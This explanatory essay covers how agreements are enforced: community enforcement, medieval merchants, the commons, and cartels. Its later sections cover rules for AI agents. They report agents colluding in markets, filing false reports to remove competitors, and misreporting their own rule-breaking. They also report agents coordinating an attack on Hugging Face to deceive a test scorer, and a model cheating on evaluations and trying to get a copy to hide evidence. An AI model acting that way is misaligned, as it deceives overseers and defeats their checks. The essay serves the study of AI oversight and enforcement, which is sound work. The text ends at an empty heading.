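*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI that shared their aims might run things better and give them more effective control over their situation. The essay also asks whether society could deal with problems as they appear. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, which defends the original argument, replies that even giving everyone a perfectly loyal AI representative might not solve collective action problems. States in an arms race could each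 have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree. The reply leaves open whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how much leverage people would need over an AI that did not care about them at all. Let x be the share of resources people need to be as well off as before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without them, and γ the damage they could do to it if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the same output. A deal that leaves people no worse off than before is possible only if

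x < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose people need 30% of resources, which is also enough to keep them working. If the AI can produce 60% of its full output without them, it will give up any share below 40% to keep their help, so a deal is possible. If it can produce 90% without them, it will give up less than 10%, and people cannot get what they need. A credible threat to destroy a quarter of its full output would raise that limit to 35% and make a deal possible again. Even then, people might settle for less than they need if the AI bargains better.

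Mohseni assumes that θ rises and γ falls as AI becomes more capable, but does not derive this from the model. The assumption could fail if people keep finding new tasks that AI needs them for. Mohseni also cites Matthew Barnett's opposing argument that an AI which no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. This argument is somewhat reassuring if the AI wants little, as in the jungle, where the strong leave whatever they cannot consume, but less so if the AI can always use more land and energy.

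A government could preserve some of the public's leverage, for example by requiring that human soldiers and police carry out any use of force against citizens. They could still refuse an order, but the force would be slower and more expensive. The rule would be easier to maintain for domestic policing than for national defence, where a rival that automated its army could gain an advantage.

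## Enforcing agreements without a state

When courts are too corrupt, distant or weak to enforce an agreement, the people who made it can still punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him again. Others who hear what he did can refuse too. This practice, called community enforcement, deters a cheat only if he expects to lose more in future dealings than he gains by cheating now.

### What future trade must be worth

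Suppose two merchants trade once a month, and each gains 20 from an honest deal. Either could gain an extra 100 by cheating, but the other would then never trade with him again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a gain of 1 next month. The cheat loses 20δ next month, 20δ² the month after and so on, which adds up to 20 × δ/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays if

100 ≤ 20 × δ / (1 − δ)

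This requires a δ of at least 5/6. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the theory, gives the general rule that the gain from cheating must be no more than δ/(1 − δ) times what the cheater loses in each later period.

The discount factor reflects both impatience and the risk that trade will end. A merchant who values next month as much as this one, but has a one in six chance each month of going out of business, has a δ of 5/6.

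A merchant who cheats one of his many partners may lose only some of his trade, because few of the others hear about it. If he loses 40% of it, cheating costs him 8 a month instead of 20, and δ must be at least 100/108, or about 0.93, to keep him honest. Slow news is worse, because he can cheat again before it spreads. If he can cheat a new partner every month for T months before everyone drops him, honesty is at least as profitable as cheating only if δᵀ ≥ 5/6. With ten months, δ must be at least about 0.98.

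Even courts that work well cannot enforce some promises, such as an employer's promise of a bonus for good judgement, which no court could measure. Economists call such an agreement a relational contract, because the two sides keep to it only to preserve a relationship they value. Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) shows that the employer will pay a bonus only if it is no larger than the future gains that would be lost if the two sides parted. If those gains are 20 a month and δ is 5/6, the worker can believe a promise of 100 but not one of 150. The limit depends on the gains of both sides together, because a lower basic salary can shift some of the worker's gains to the employer.

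### Cheats among strangers

In a large market, a merchant may never meet the same partner twice or learn the name of the person who cheated him. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that honesty is possible even then. Each trader deals honestly until someone cheats him, then cheats everyone he meets. The number of cheaters roughly doubles each round at first, so one act of cheating could ruin a market of 1,000 traders in little more than ten rounds. A patient trader stays honest because the collapse would eventually hurt him too.

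Wolitzky thinks this result, known as contagion, is too optimistic about large groups, where a few people will cheat whatever happens. Suppose each of 10,000 traders has a 1% chance of being a habitual cheat. An ordinary trader who cheats then joins about 100 others, which hardly affects how anyone treats him. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that honesty then collapses in any large enough anonymous market, however patient the traders are. It also collapses if traders can recognise each other but each pair meets too rarely.

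Gossip can solve the problem. If partners tell each other what they think of everyone else before they trade, each conversation carries more information as the market grows, and honesty becomes possible again.

Kandori had a second result, in which every trader carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes according to fixed rules. The group can then sustain any outcome that benefits all its members. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, describe one such rule. A trader who cheats must deal honestly with his next partner, who is allowed to cheat him, and after that he is back in good standing. Suppose an honest deal brings each side 1, cheating an honest partner brings α, and the victim loses β. Cheating gains a trader α − 1 now and costs him 1 + β at the next deal, so he stays honest if

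δ(1 + β) ≥ α − 1

A trader who has cheated must also prefer accepting his punishment to cheating again, which requires δ(1 + β) ≥ β. If α is 3 and β is 2, both conditions hold when δ is at least 2/3. Punishment can therefore be short, as long as every trader knows whom to punish.

### A judge without police

In a big market it would cost too much to keep everyone informed about everyone else. Milgrom and colleagues argue that medieval merchants solved this with private judges who applied the "law merchant", a body of commercial custom. In their model, the judge mainly keeps records:

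1. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge to check whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant who made the check and was cheated can bring a complaint, and the judge may award damages.
4. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records it, and future partners will find out when they check.

The judge cannot seize anything, so a merchant pays damages only to avoid losing his future trade. A merchant who gains 20 a month and has a δ of 5/6 will pay up to 100. The damages a judge can enforce are therefore limited by the value of that trade, just as a fine on a poor company is limited by what the company can pay. Fees lower the limit further. If checking costs 4 a deal, trade is worth only 16 a month, and δ must be at least 0.86 to deter a merchant who would gain 100 by cheating.

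Merchants need an incentive to take the first step, checking the records, because they might otherwise save the fee and rely on other people's checks to deter cheating. Under the rules, only someone who has checked can bring a complaint, so merchants who want protection have to pay for the records.

A judge could also threaten to damage an honest merchant's reputation unless he paid a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats, but they do not claim to have covered them all.

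### Did medieval merchants manage without courts?

Milgrom and colleagues had in mind the Champagne fairs, where merchants from across Europe traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, dispute their account of the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts and from the 1170s appointed wardens for the fairs. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Foreign merchants sometimes chose to sue in town courts instead, which suggests they trusted those courts to be reasonably fair.

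The counts also used boycotts. After people from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants until the victims received compensation. Kadens goes further in *The Medieval Law Merchant* and calls the traditional story of a medieval law merchant a myth. The model still explains what a record keeper can achieve, but Champagne is poor evidence that records are enough to enforce agreements without a state.

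The economic historian Avner Greif found another example in the letters of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily lie about the sale price. In articles from 1989 and 1993, Greif argued that members of the group hired each other as agents and all refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. In about 1055, merchants accused Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, of embezzlement. According to Greif, traders as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he had compensated the victim.

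Greif also explained why a merchant would join a boycott of an agent who had cheated someone else. An agent whom nobody else will hire has little future business to lose, so he would need higher pay to stay honest. Even a merchant who doesn't care about the victim therefore prefers an agent with a clean record.

Edwards and Ogilvie challenged this account too, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They argued that the traders used courts and worked with outsiders, and that the letters do not show the group punishing cheats collectively. Greif replied in the same year that many of the lawsuits they cited did not concern long-distance trade, and that courts played only a marginal role in disputes with agents.

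Both sides accept that a good reputation was valuable to these merchants. Greif's evidence that they seldom sued their agents is relevant but not decisive, because an agent may have behaved well for fear of a court that his employer never had to use. The safest conclusion is that reputation did much to keep agents honest in a society that also had courts.

### Diamonds, pastures and a laboratory

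Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes a modern group, the Diamond Dealers Club in New York, whose members agree to take their disputes to the club's arbitrators. The proceedings stay secret if the loser pays. If he refuses, the club displays his name and tells diamond exchanges around the world. Secrecy gives the loser a reason to pay, because he still has a reputation to protect. But New York courts will also enforce an arbitrator's award, so this is another boycott backed by a state.

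The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation canal. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. Neighbours could easily count the cows, and the official who fined violators kept half of each fine.

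Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear membership, rules that the users could change, and monitors who answered to the users. Penalties usually began small and rose for repeat offenders. A small first penalty does little harm if the violation was a mistake, and it shows everyone else that somebody is watching. She compared these cases with failed ones, but case histories make it hard to say how much each feature contributed. One of her conditions was that the government should not interfere with the users' right to organise.

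Ties between neighbours also seem to matter. Wolitzky describes research by Miguel and Gugerty on rural schools in Kenya. In ethnically mixed areas, school committees put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees, and schools had less money. Miguel and Gugerty argue that this is because people can punish members of their own group, whom they meet and depend on, more easily than outsiders.

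Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested community enforcement in a laboratory in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). Groups of eight people drew income from a shared resource that paid less to everyone when they overused it. In some groups members could talk, and in some they could pay a small fee to fine one another. The figures are shares of the largest possible gain from the resource.

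| Arrangement | Gain | Gain after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, fines imposed by the researchers | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, fines chosen by the group | 93% | 90% |

Talking raised people's gains even though nobody could enforce their agreements. Fines without talking left people worse off than having no fines, because they spent so much punishing each other, partly in revenge.

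Groups that chose to have fines did best, but there were only a handful of them, and they may have been more cooperative from the start. Groups that rejected fines reached just 56%. The fairer comparison is among groups that talked once. After fees and fines, the gain was 55% for those without fines and 67% for those that had fines imposed on them, so punishment still seems to help when people have first agreed what deserves it.

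### When to appoint an enforcer

In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky ask when a group should give one member the job of punishing cheats. She gives up something each time she punishes, but she does it because she benefits from the others' cooperation, and they will stop cooperating if she lets a cheat go. If their cooperation is worth 20 a month to her and her monthly discount factor δ is 5/6, she will give up as much as 100 to punish one cheat. If the cheat loses 3 for each unit she gives up, he faces a penalty of 300.

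Adding a boycott can reduce the total penalty. In the basic model, people who withdraw their cooperation from a cheat also deprive the enforcer of its benefits. Suppose they withdraw cooperation worth 10 to the cheat and 10 to the enforcer. She now has 10 less to gain from punishing him, so she will spend 10 less on it. If each unit she spends lowers his payoff by 3, this spares him 30, and the total penalty falls by 20. If each unit lowered his payoff by 0.5, it would spare him 5, and the total penalty would rise by 5.

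Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the group should leave punishment entirely to the enforcer if each unit of payoff she gives up to punish always reduces the cheat's payoff by at least one unit. If her punishments are less effective than that, the group should combine them with some withdrawal of cooperation. Either way, she should punish each offence only once, because a cheat who expects further punishment has less reason to start cooperating again.

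An enforcer is most useful in a large group of patient people. In a small, impatient group with weak means of punishment, she would do more good by working alongside everyone else than by enforcing. When the community enforces agreements by itself, one mistake can start a feud, but with an enforcer the group breaks down only if she makes a mistake too.

The community still has to discipline the enforcer. Higher officials can punish lower ones, but the people at the top do their job only because everyone else would otherwise stop cooperating. This ends Hurwicz's regress of guardians much as his elections do. However, the enforcers in the model misbehave mainly by failing to punish, and an enforcer who can take what people produce has much less to fear from losing their goodwill.

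*The Complementarity between Community and Government in Enforcing Norms and Contracts* (Jackson and Xing, 2019) finds that courts and communities strengthen each other. In its model, neighbours shun anyone a court has convicted of cheating. If the factory owner would lose goodwill worth 100 on top of a fine of 400, his expected penalty rises from 160 to 200. Shunning an offender can weaken an official's reason to act in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, but not in this one, because the government pays for enforcement out of a budget.

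The effect depends on accurate convictions. If corrupt police accuse enough innocent people, neighbours stop treating a conviction as a sign of guilt, and the extra penalty disappears. A government that wants to use publicity as a punishment should therefore first make sure its courts are reliable.

### Last deals, other options and new names

Repeated dealing stops enforcing agreements when both sides know which deal will be the last. Neither has any future trade to lose on that deal, so both cheat. Since they will cheat then, being honest on the deal before it protects no future trade, and the same reasoning applies back to the first deal. An uncertain ending avoids this, because there is always some chance of another deal. If the end date is fixed, each merchant could leave a deposit of 100 with someone they both trust and lose it if they cheat.

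A trader may also stop needing the group. If he can earn 12 a month elsewhere, expulsion costs him only 8 a month, and δ must again be about 0.93. His partners may not know how good his alternatives are. In Marina Halac's *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), an employer with bargaining power wants to make her alternatives look worse than they are, so that workers believe her when she promises large bonuses that she then doesn't pay. A group should therefore watch for members who are building business outside it.

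Online marketplaces have a further problem because a cheat can come back under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If a new name is free, a marketplace cannot treat a cheat worse than it treats a newcomer, so it has to treat newcomers badly to deter cheating. In the merchants' example, a trader with a δ of 0.95 would lose just over 100 if he earned nothing in his first six months under a new name, which is enough to deter him, but honest newcomers would lose the same amount.

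As an alternative, Friedman and Resnick propose a free identifier that nobody can replace. A trusted body would issue one to each person without revealing who held it. Traders could stay anonymous, but they could not start again with a clean record. The scheme brings back a central authority, though one with a much narrower job than a court.

Ratings also have to be honest. Wolitzky cites a study of eBay by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, which found strong evidence that sellers in 2006 and 2007 retaliated against bad ratings with bad ratings of their own. A buyer who feared retaliation had a reason not to report a bad experience. In 2008 eBay changed its rules to stop sellers from retaliating.

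### Cartels use the same tools

Companies that secretly fix prices can't ask a court to enforce their agreement, so they rely on repeated dealing too. A company that undercuts the agreed price gains sales at first but loses the high price once the others respond. Members therefore need good records of each other's behaviour. In the early 1990s, a cartel of companies that made lysine, an animal feed additive, shared monthly sales figures to see who was selling too much.

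Anything that helps honest traders watch each other can also help a cartel. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard reported in 1997 that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. They found no sign that higher demand or costs explained the rise. The most likely reason is that companies could now see a rival's discount and match it quickly, so nobody gained much by offering one.

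### AI agents that trade with one another

An AI agent that buys and sells for its operator could check a record before every deal at almost no cost, which would remove one of the main expenses in Milgrom and colleagues' model. It could also keep track of far more partners than a merchant can. Because agents may deal many times an hour, they have little reason to discount the next deal. But a dishonest agent can cheat many partners before the first victim complains, so the record has to be updated about as fast as agents trade. The record must also be accurate, and language models have sometimes made false reports.

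The most serious of the limits here is that new identities are easy to create. An operator can rename an agent that has a bad record, or run a thousand copies that give each other good ratings. As with insurance, the record should therefore follow the operator or registered company. This also helps with the last deal, because an agent that exists for a single task has no future trade to lose, but its operator usually does. Where nobody can identify the operator, the marketplace could demand a deposit at least as large as the gain from cheating.

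An operator may also leave a marketplace where its agents have a bad reputation. If several marketplaces share their records, the operator has fewer places to go. A boycott still won't deter an operator that no longer needs any marketplace, or one powerful enough to take what it wants.

Price-fixing could become easier, because agents can watch competitors' prices constantly. A secret discount that would earn a seller an extra 100 over a month earns only about 3 if competitors match it within a day. A marketplace can reduce this risk by not showing sellers the price of every deal their competitors make. It can still publish which sellers have broken their contracts, which buyers need to know.

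## What AI agents have done when placed under rules

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents respond to rules, mostly in simulations where the enforcer is a program that nobody can bribe, lobby or outspend. These experiments leave out many of the ways enforcement fails among people and companies, but they let researchers change one rule at a time and compare the results.

### A written ban and an enforced one

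*Institutional AI* compared a written ban on collusion with an enforced one. In its simulated market, two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much to make of the same two products. The price of each product fell as the firms' combined output of it rose. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the market, so that each made mostly one product and faced little competition in it.

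The experiment had three conditions, each with 90 runs spread over six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, there was no rule against market division. In the second, the firms' instructions contained a written ban on it. In the third, a program checked the public sales figures for signs of market division and gave a suspected firm a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. Firms could also regain good standing.

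Collusion was severe in 50% of the runs without a rule and 5.6% of the runs with sanctions. On a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), the average score fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban alone made no reliable difference, as the enforcement condition predicts when the expected penalty is zero.

The experiment is good evidence that penalties can change the behaviour of these models. But firms facing sanctions also received a notice about their status in every round, so some of the effect may come from the reminders. The experiment also measured collusion by much the same signs the program checked for, so it could have missed firms that learned to avoid the suspicious pattern while still keeping prices high.

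### Agents that would rather reward than punish

Community enforcement works only if some members will give up something of their own to punish a cheat. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would do so in a 15-round game with seven agents. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes, so it earns most by contributing nothing.

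Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, a member can spend one token to raise another member's payoff by one or lower it by three. In the table, a free rider is any agent that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
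| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium setting) | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |

The last three models in the list are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others. One o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff because the group it had joined could not enforce cooperation. The agent was correct and broke no rule, so the result does not show that reasoning models are more likely to break rules. The comparison is also narrow, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and the researchers ran o1-preview only once. Developers have since released much more capable models.

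People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Rewards were enough to keep Llama's groups cooperating, but they are an expensive way to enforce a rule because each one costs something, while a threat of punishment costs nothing as long as everyone obeys. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence at all. A group that hardly ever punishes would be easy for a determined cheat to exploit.

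### Reports as a weapon against competitors

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report each other for breaking rules, and found that some used the reports to get rid of competitors. They built three simulated environments:

- **Advertising.** Agents write advertisements, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourites.
- **Chatbots.** Two agents answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the better answer.
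- **Fishery.** Agents share a lake of 3,000 fish, which collapses for everyone if they catch too many.

The agents received rules adapted from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code on responsible fishing. In the simplest design, a single report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt deliberately made half the agents in each run bad. They created some by training a Qwen3 model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, all unrelated to the three environments. They gave others aggressive instructions, ranging from an order to win at all costs to an explicit suggestion to use reports against competitors. The good agents had either similar training on good advice and secure code or friendly instructions.

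The trained bad agents broke the rules much more often than the good ones. In the advertising and chatbot environments, the bad agents also filed many false reports, although reporting never came up in their training. Agents that had followed the rules disappeared nearly as fast as those that had broken them. One bad agent reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B.

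In the fishery, the trained bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. An advertiser benefits when any competitor is removed, honest or not. A fisher benefits most from removing whoever is emptying the lake, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report accurately. Another possible explanation is that agents could see how many fish everyone had caught, which is easier to judge than whether an advertisement is misleading.

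Agents ordered to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most agents in the fishery were gone within three rounds. Self-interest did not prevent this. A designer who relies on competitors to report each other should therefore ask whether a true report benefits the reporter more than a false one, and whether the agents will notice the difference.

These agents had some encouragement to report. Their instructions made reporting violations every agent's responsibility and warned that a report could lead to a ban. In the chatbot environment, Ye and Steinhardt also reminded all agents to think about their ranking and about reporting their last opponent, because they rarely did so in early trials. Some "false" reports may have been true, because the model that decided which agents had broken the rules missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that a stronger model identified.

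### Making false reports expensive

The simplest improvement is to check a report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a small, cheap language model as the checker. This protects some innocent agents, but a false reporter can try again in the next round without penalty. A harsher design also removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report.

The other two designs give each agent a reliability score:

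reliability = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + penalty for false reports)

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. When an agent reports another, its reliability counts towards a total for the accused, and the checker examines the accused only once that total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check by itself, while one with a poor record needs others to make the same accusation.

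If the penalty is 1 for each false report, an agent can file one false report for every two valid ones and still score 2/3. To prevent this, the last design adds a penalty of 3 for the first false report, 6 for the second and 9 for the third. An agent then needs six valid reports to keep a score of 2/3 after one false report, and 18 after two. Out of 100 reports, an agent could file 33 false ones under the first formula and still score at least 2/3, but only five under the second.

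The table compares how well the designs picked out rule-breakers. A design that always removed rule-breakers at twice the rate of rule-keepers would score 2, and one that removed agents at random would score 1. The first three columns of scores are for trained bad agents, and the last gives each design's worst result across all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

| Design | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishery | Worst result |
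|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability score with rising penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The design with rising penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Ye and Steinhardt report that, when removing the same share of violators, their best design wrongly removed half as many agents as the simplest one. Removing false reporters usually worked best against agents instructed to abuse the system, but among the trained chatbots it did worse than chance because it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake.

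Small differences between the scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt retested the design with rising penalties, using half as many runs, it scored 3.40 in the advertising environment instead of 2.76.

In the factory example, a score of 1.33 would mean that if factories that dump face punishment with probability 0.4, factories that obey face it with probability 0.30. Only the difference between these probabilities deters dumping. The deterrent is therefore (0.4 − 0.30) × 400 = 40, which is less than the 100 a factory saves by dumping, so the rule fails. At a score of 2.76, an obedient factory's probability of punishment falls to about 0.145 and the deterrent rises to 102, just enough to outweigh the savings.

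Ye and Steinhardt measured which agents each design removed, but did not test whether the threat of removal made bad agents behave better. They chose to make half the agents bad, so the results do not show how common such agents are. They acknowledge that real agents do not divide neatly into good and bad, that an adversary might learn to fool the checker, and that they tried no penalty milder than removal. An operator could also replace a discredited agent with a new one whose score starts at 2/3, unless the old agent's record followed the operator.

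### Agents that misreport their own conduct

An enforcer that saves money by asking agents what they did may get false answers from some of them. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule in simulated work tasks. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed to have complied in 12 of 20 cases, and Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19. Qwen 3.8 27B made no false claims of compliance in its 10 cases, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made none in its five.

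*The Agent Knew* (2026) looked at agents that broke a rule after reading the fact that should have stopped them. Gemma 4 did this in 13% of runs, and 5% of the reports that followed were false. The figures were 5% and 7% for gpt-oss, 3% and 71% for Muse, and 2% and 46% for Qwen 3.8. Muse and Qwen broke rules least often, but when they did, their reports were the most likely to be false.

The two studies had different results for Gemma and Qwen, so an agent's honesty in one kind of task is a poor guide to its honesty in another. Both studies give operators a reason to keep a log that the agent cannot alter, much as the Danish tax authority relies on employers' figures. *The Agent Knew* also found that asking for permission after acting was a warning sign. In a further 1,081 violations, 70% of reports were false when the agent had done this, compared with 8% when it had not. The sign was of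 little use for Muse, which lied about 70% of the time whether or not it had asked.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

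METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked rather than steal the answers. Many had received tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer and reject any obtained illegitimately. Instead of giving up, they looked for ways to deceive the scorer.

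Under Hurwicz's test, enforcement succeeds only if some legal strategy is better than the illegal ones. An agent given an impossible task can pass only by cheating. A test designer could change this by rewarding well-supported reports that a task is impossible.

A heavier penalty does little to deter an agent that expects to deceive the scorer, just as a higher fine does not stop a factory that can move abroad. The enforcer has to make evasion less attractive than compliance, for instance by using several independent checks.

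The figures do not give a rate of misbehaviour for AI agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and METR studied only those that had found the others. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR also says it wanted to avoid discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in, which affected some of its decisions about the report. It stands by its conclusions, but it faced a pressure similar to that on auditors in Gujarat, who also had reason to keep a client willing to have them back.

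The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. This matters more than deciding how to punish the agents involved, because the developer could shut down all 700 and still train the next model the same way.

Some agents object when others cheat. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, describes a group of Google DeepMind agents that were working on mathematics problems when some found a way to cheat. About 9% cheated from the start, and another 5% joined them after hesitating, partly because of competition. A larger group, some 24%, refused and took steps such as warning the others, filing bug reports or proposing a fix. Such objections help only if somebody acts on them in time. The remaining 62% never noticed the cheating,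 because the cheaters moved through the problems so quickly.

### When nobody can agree on the measurement

An enforcer may be unable to tell whether a rule applies to a model. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or uses methods that the task forbids.

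| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these estimates reliable. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating also removed all data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Based on other test results, METR believed the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

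Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt by the first estimate and covered by the other two. The usual method also creates a bad incentive, because a model that cheats openly looks less capable, so its developer could avoid the safeguards. A regulator could prevent this by treating a high rate of cheating as a reason to require the safeguards until someone measures the time horizon reliably.

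Some of the misconduct happened outside tests, during OpenAI's own use of the model. OpenAI told METR about these incidents, which included attempts by the model to make another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed them, but said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misconduct, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

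The same ambiguity affects any count of violations. If factories dump waste 100 times and inspectors detect 40% of cases, the count is 40. A fall to 20 could mean that dumping has halved, or that factories now hide it better and inspectors detect only 20% of cases. An enforcer can tell the difference by planting violations and counting how many the inspectors find.

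## Keeping enforcement ahead of AI capability

An enforcer who can control this year's AI agents may be unable to control next year's. Enforcement is ahead of the agents it governs if four conditions hold:

- Somebody notices violations before they do harm.
- Somebody can stop the agent.
- The enforcer has more resources than the agent can use against it.
- The agents, operators and developers that a rule binds cannot change it.

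One condition can fail while the others hold. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI controlled the computers they were running on but did not notice the attack in time to stop it.

A designer can build the last condition into software. *Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) simulates a program that repeatedly chooses which of several agents should handle a financial task, and learns from whether the answer was right. Without limits, the program ends up choosing the same agent almost every time. The researchers therefore cap each agent's share of the work, and the learning process cannot alter the cap. If the cap is 60% and the program's next update would give one agent 70%, the system sets the share to 60% and raises an alarm. But the simulation assumes an evaluator that is always right and that no agent can influence, so it doesn't cover agents that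 deceive their evaluator.

### How quickly a lead can disappear

Suppose an enforcer starts with eight times the agents' power. Its power doubles every 12 months and theirs doubles every 4. After *t* months its lead is

8 × 2^(t/12) ÷ 2^(t/4) = 8 × 2^(−t/6)

The lead halves every six months. After about 13.6 months it falls to five-thirds, the smallest lead that deterred dumping in the contest over the factory's fine. The rule therefore fails more than four months before the agents catch up at 18 months.

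A bigger head start helps less than faster growth. Starting with 16 times the agents' power instead of eight would keep an enforcer far enough ahead for only six more months. An enforcer that started with eight times their power but doubled its own every six months would stay at least five-thirds as powerful as the agents for 27 months, and one that doubled its power every four months would never lose ground.

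The starting lead and the enforcer's growth rate are invented. The four-month figure comes from METR's time horizons, which double about every four months according to Fudan University's summary of a June 2026 report by Anthropic. Time horizons do not measure power, since an agent that can finish a task twice as long does not have twice the money or ability to resist an enforcer. Its power might hardly change for a year and then jump when it learned to copy itself reliably.

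The four-month figure may also be out of date. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but called that estimate very uncertain too.

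If the agents in the example doubled their power every two months, the enforcer's lead would fall to five-thirds in 5.4 months and vanish in 7.2. This projection is probably too pessimistic, because the June figure already includes some of the recent acceleration. METR's estimate also relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. But progress could speed up again if AI takes over more of the research. A designer should therefore test a scheme against several growth rates.

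Outsiders also tend to learn of an acceleration late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned on METR's website in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that even public models are becoming hard to assess.

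### Why enforcement might keep up

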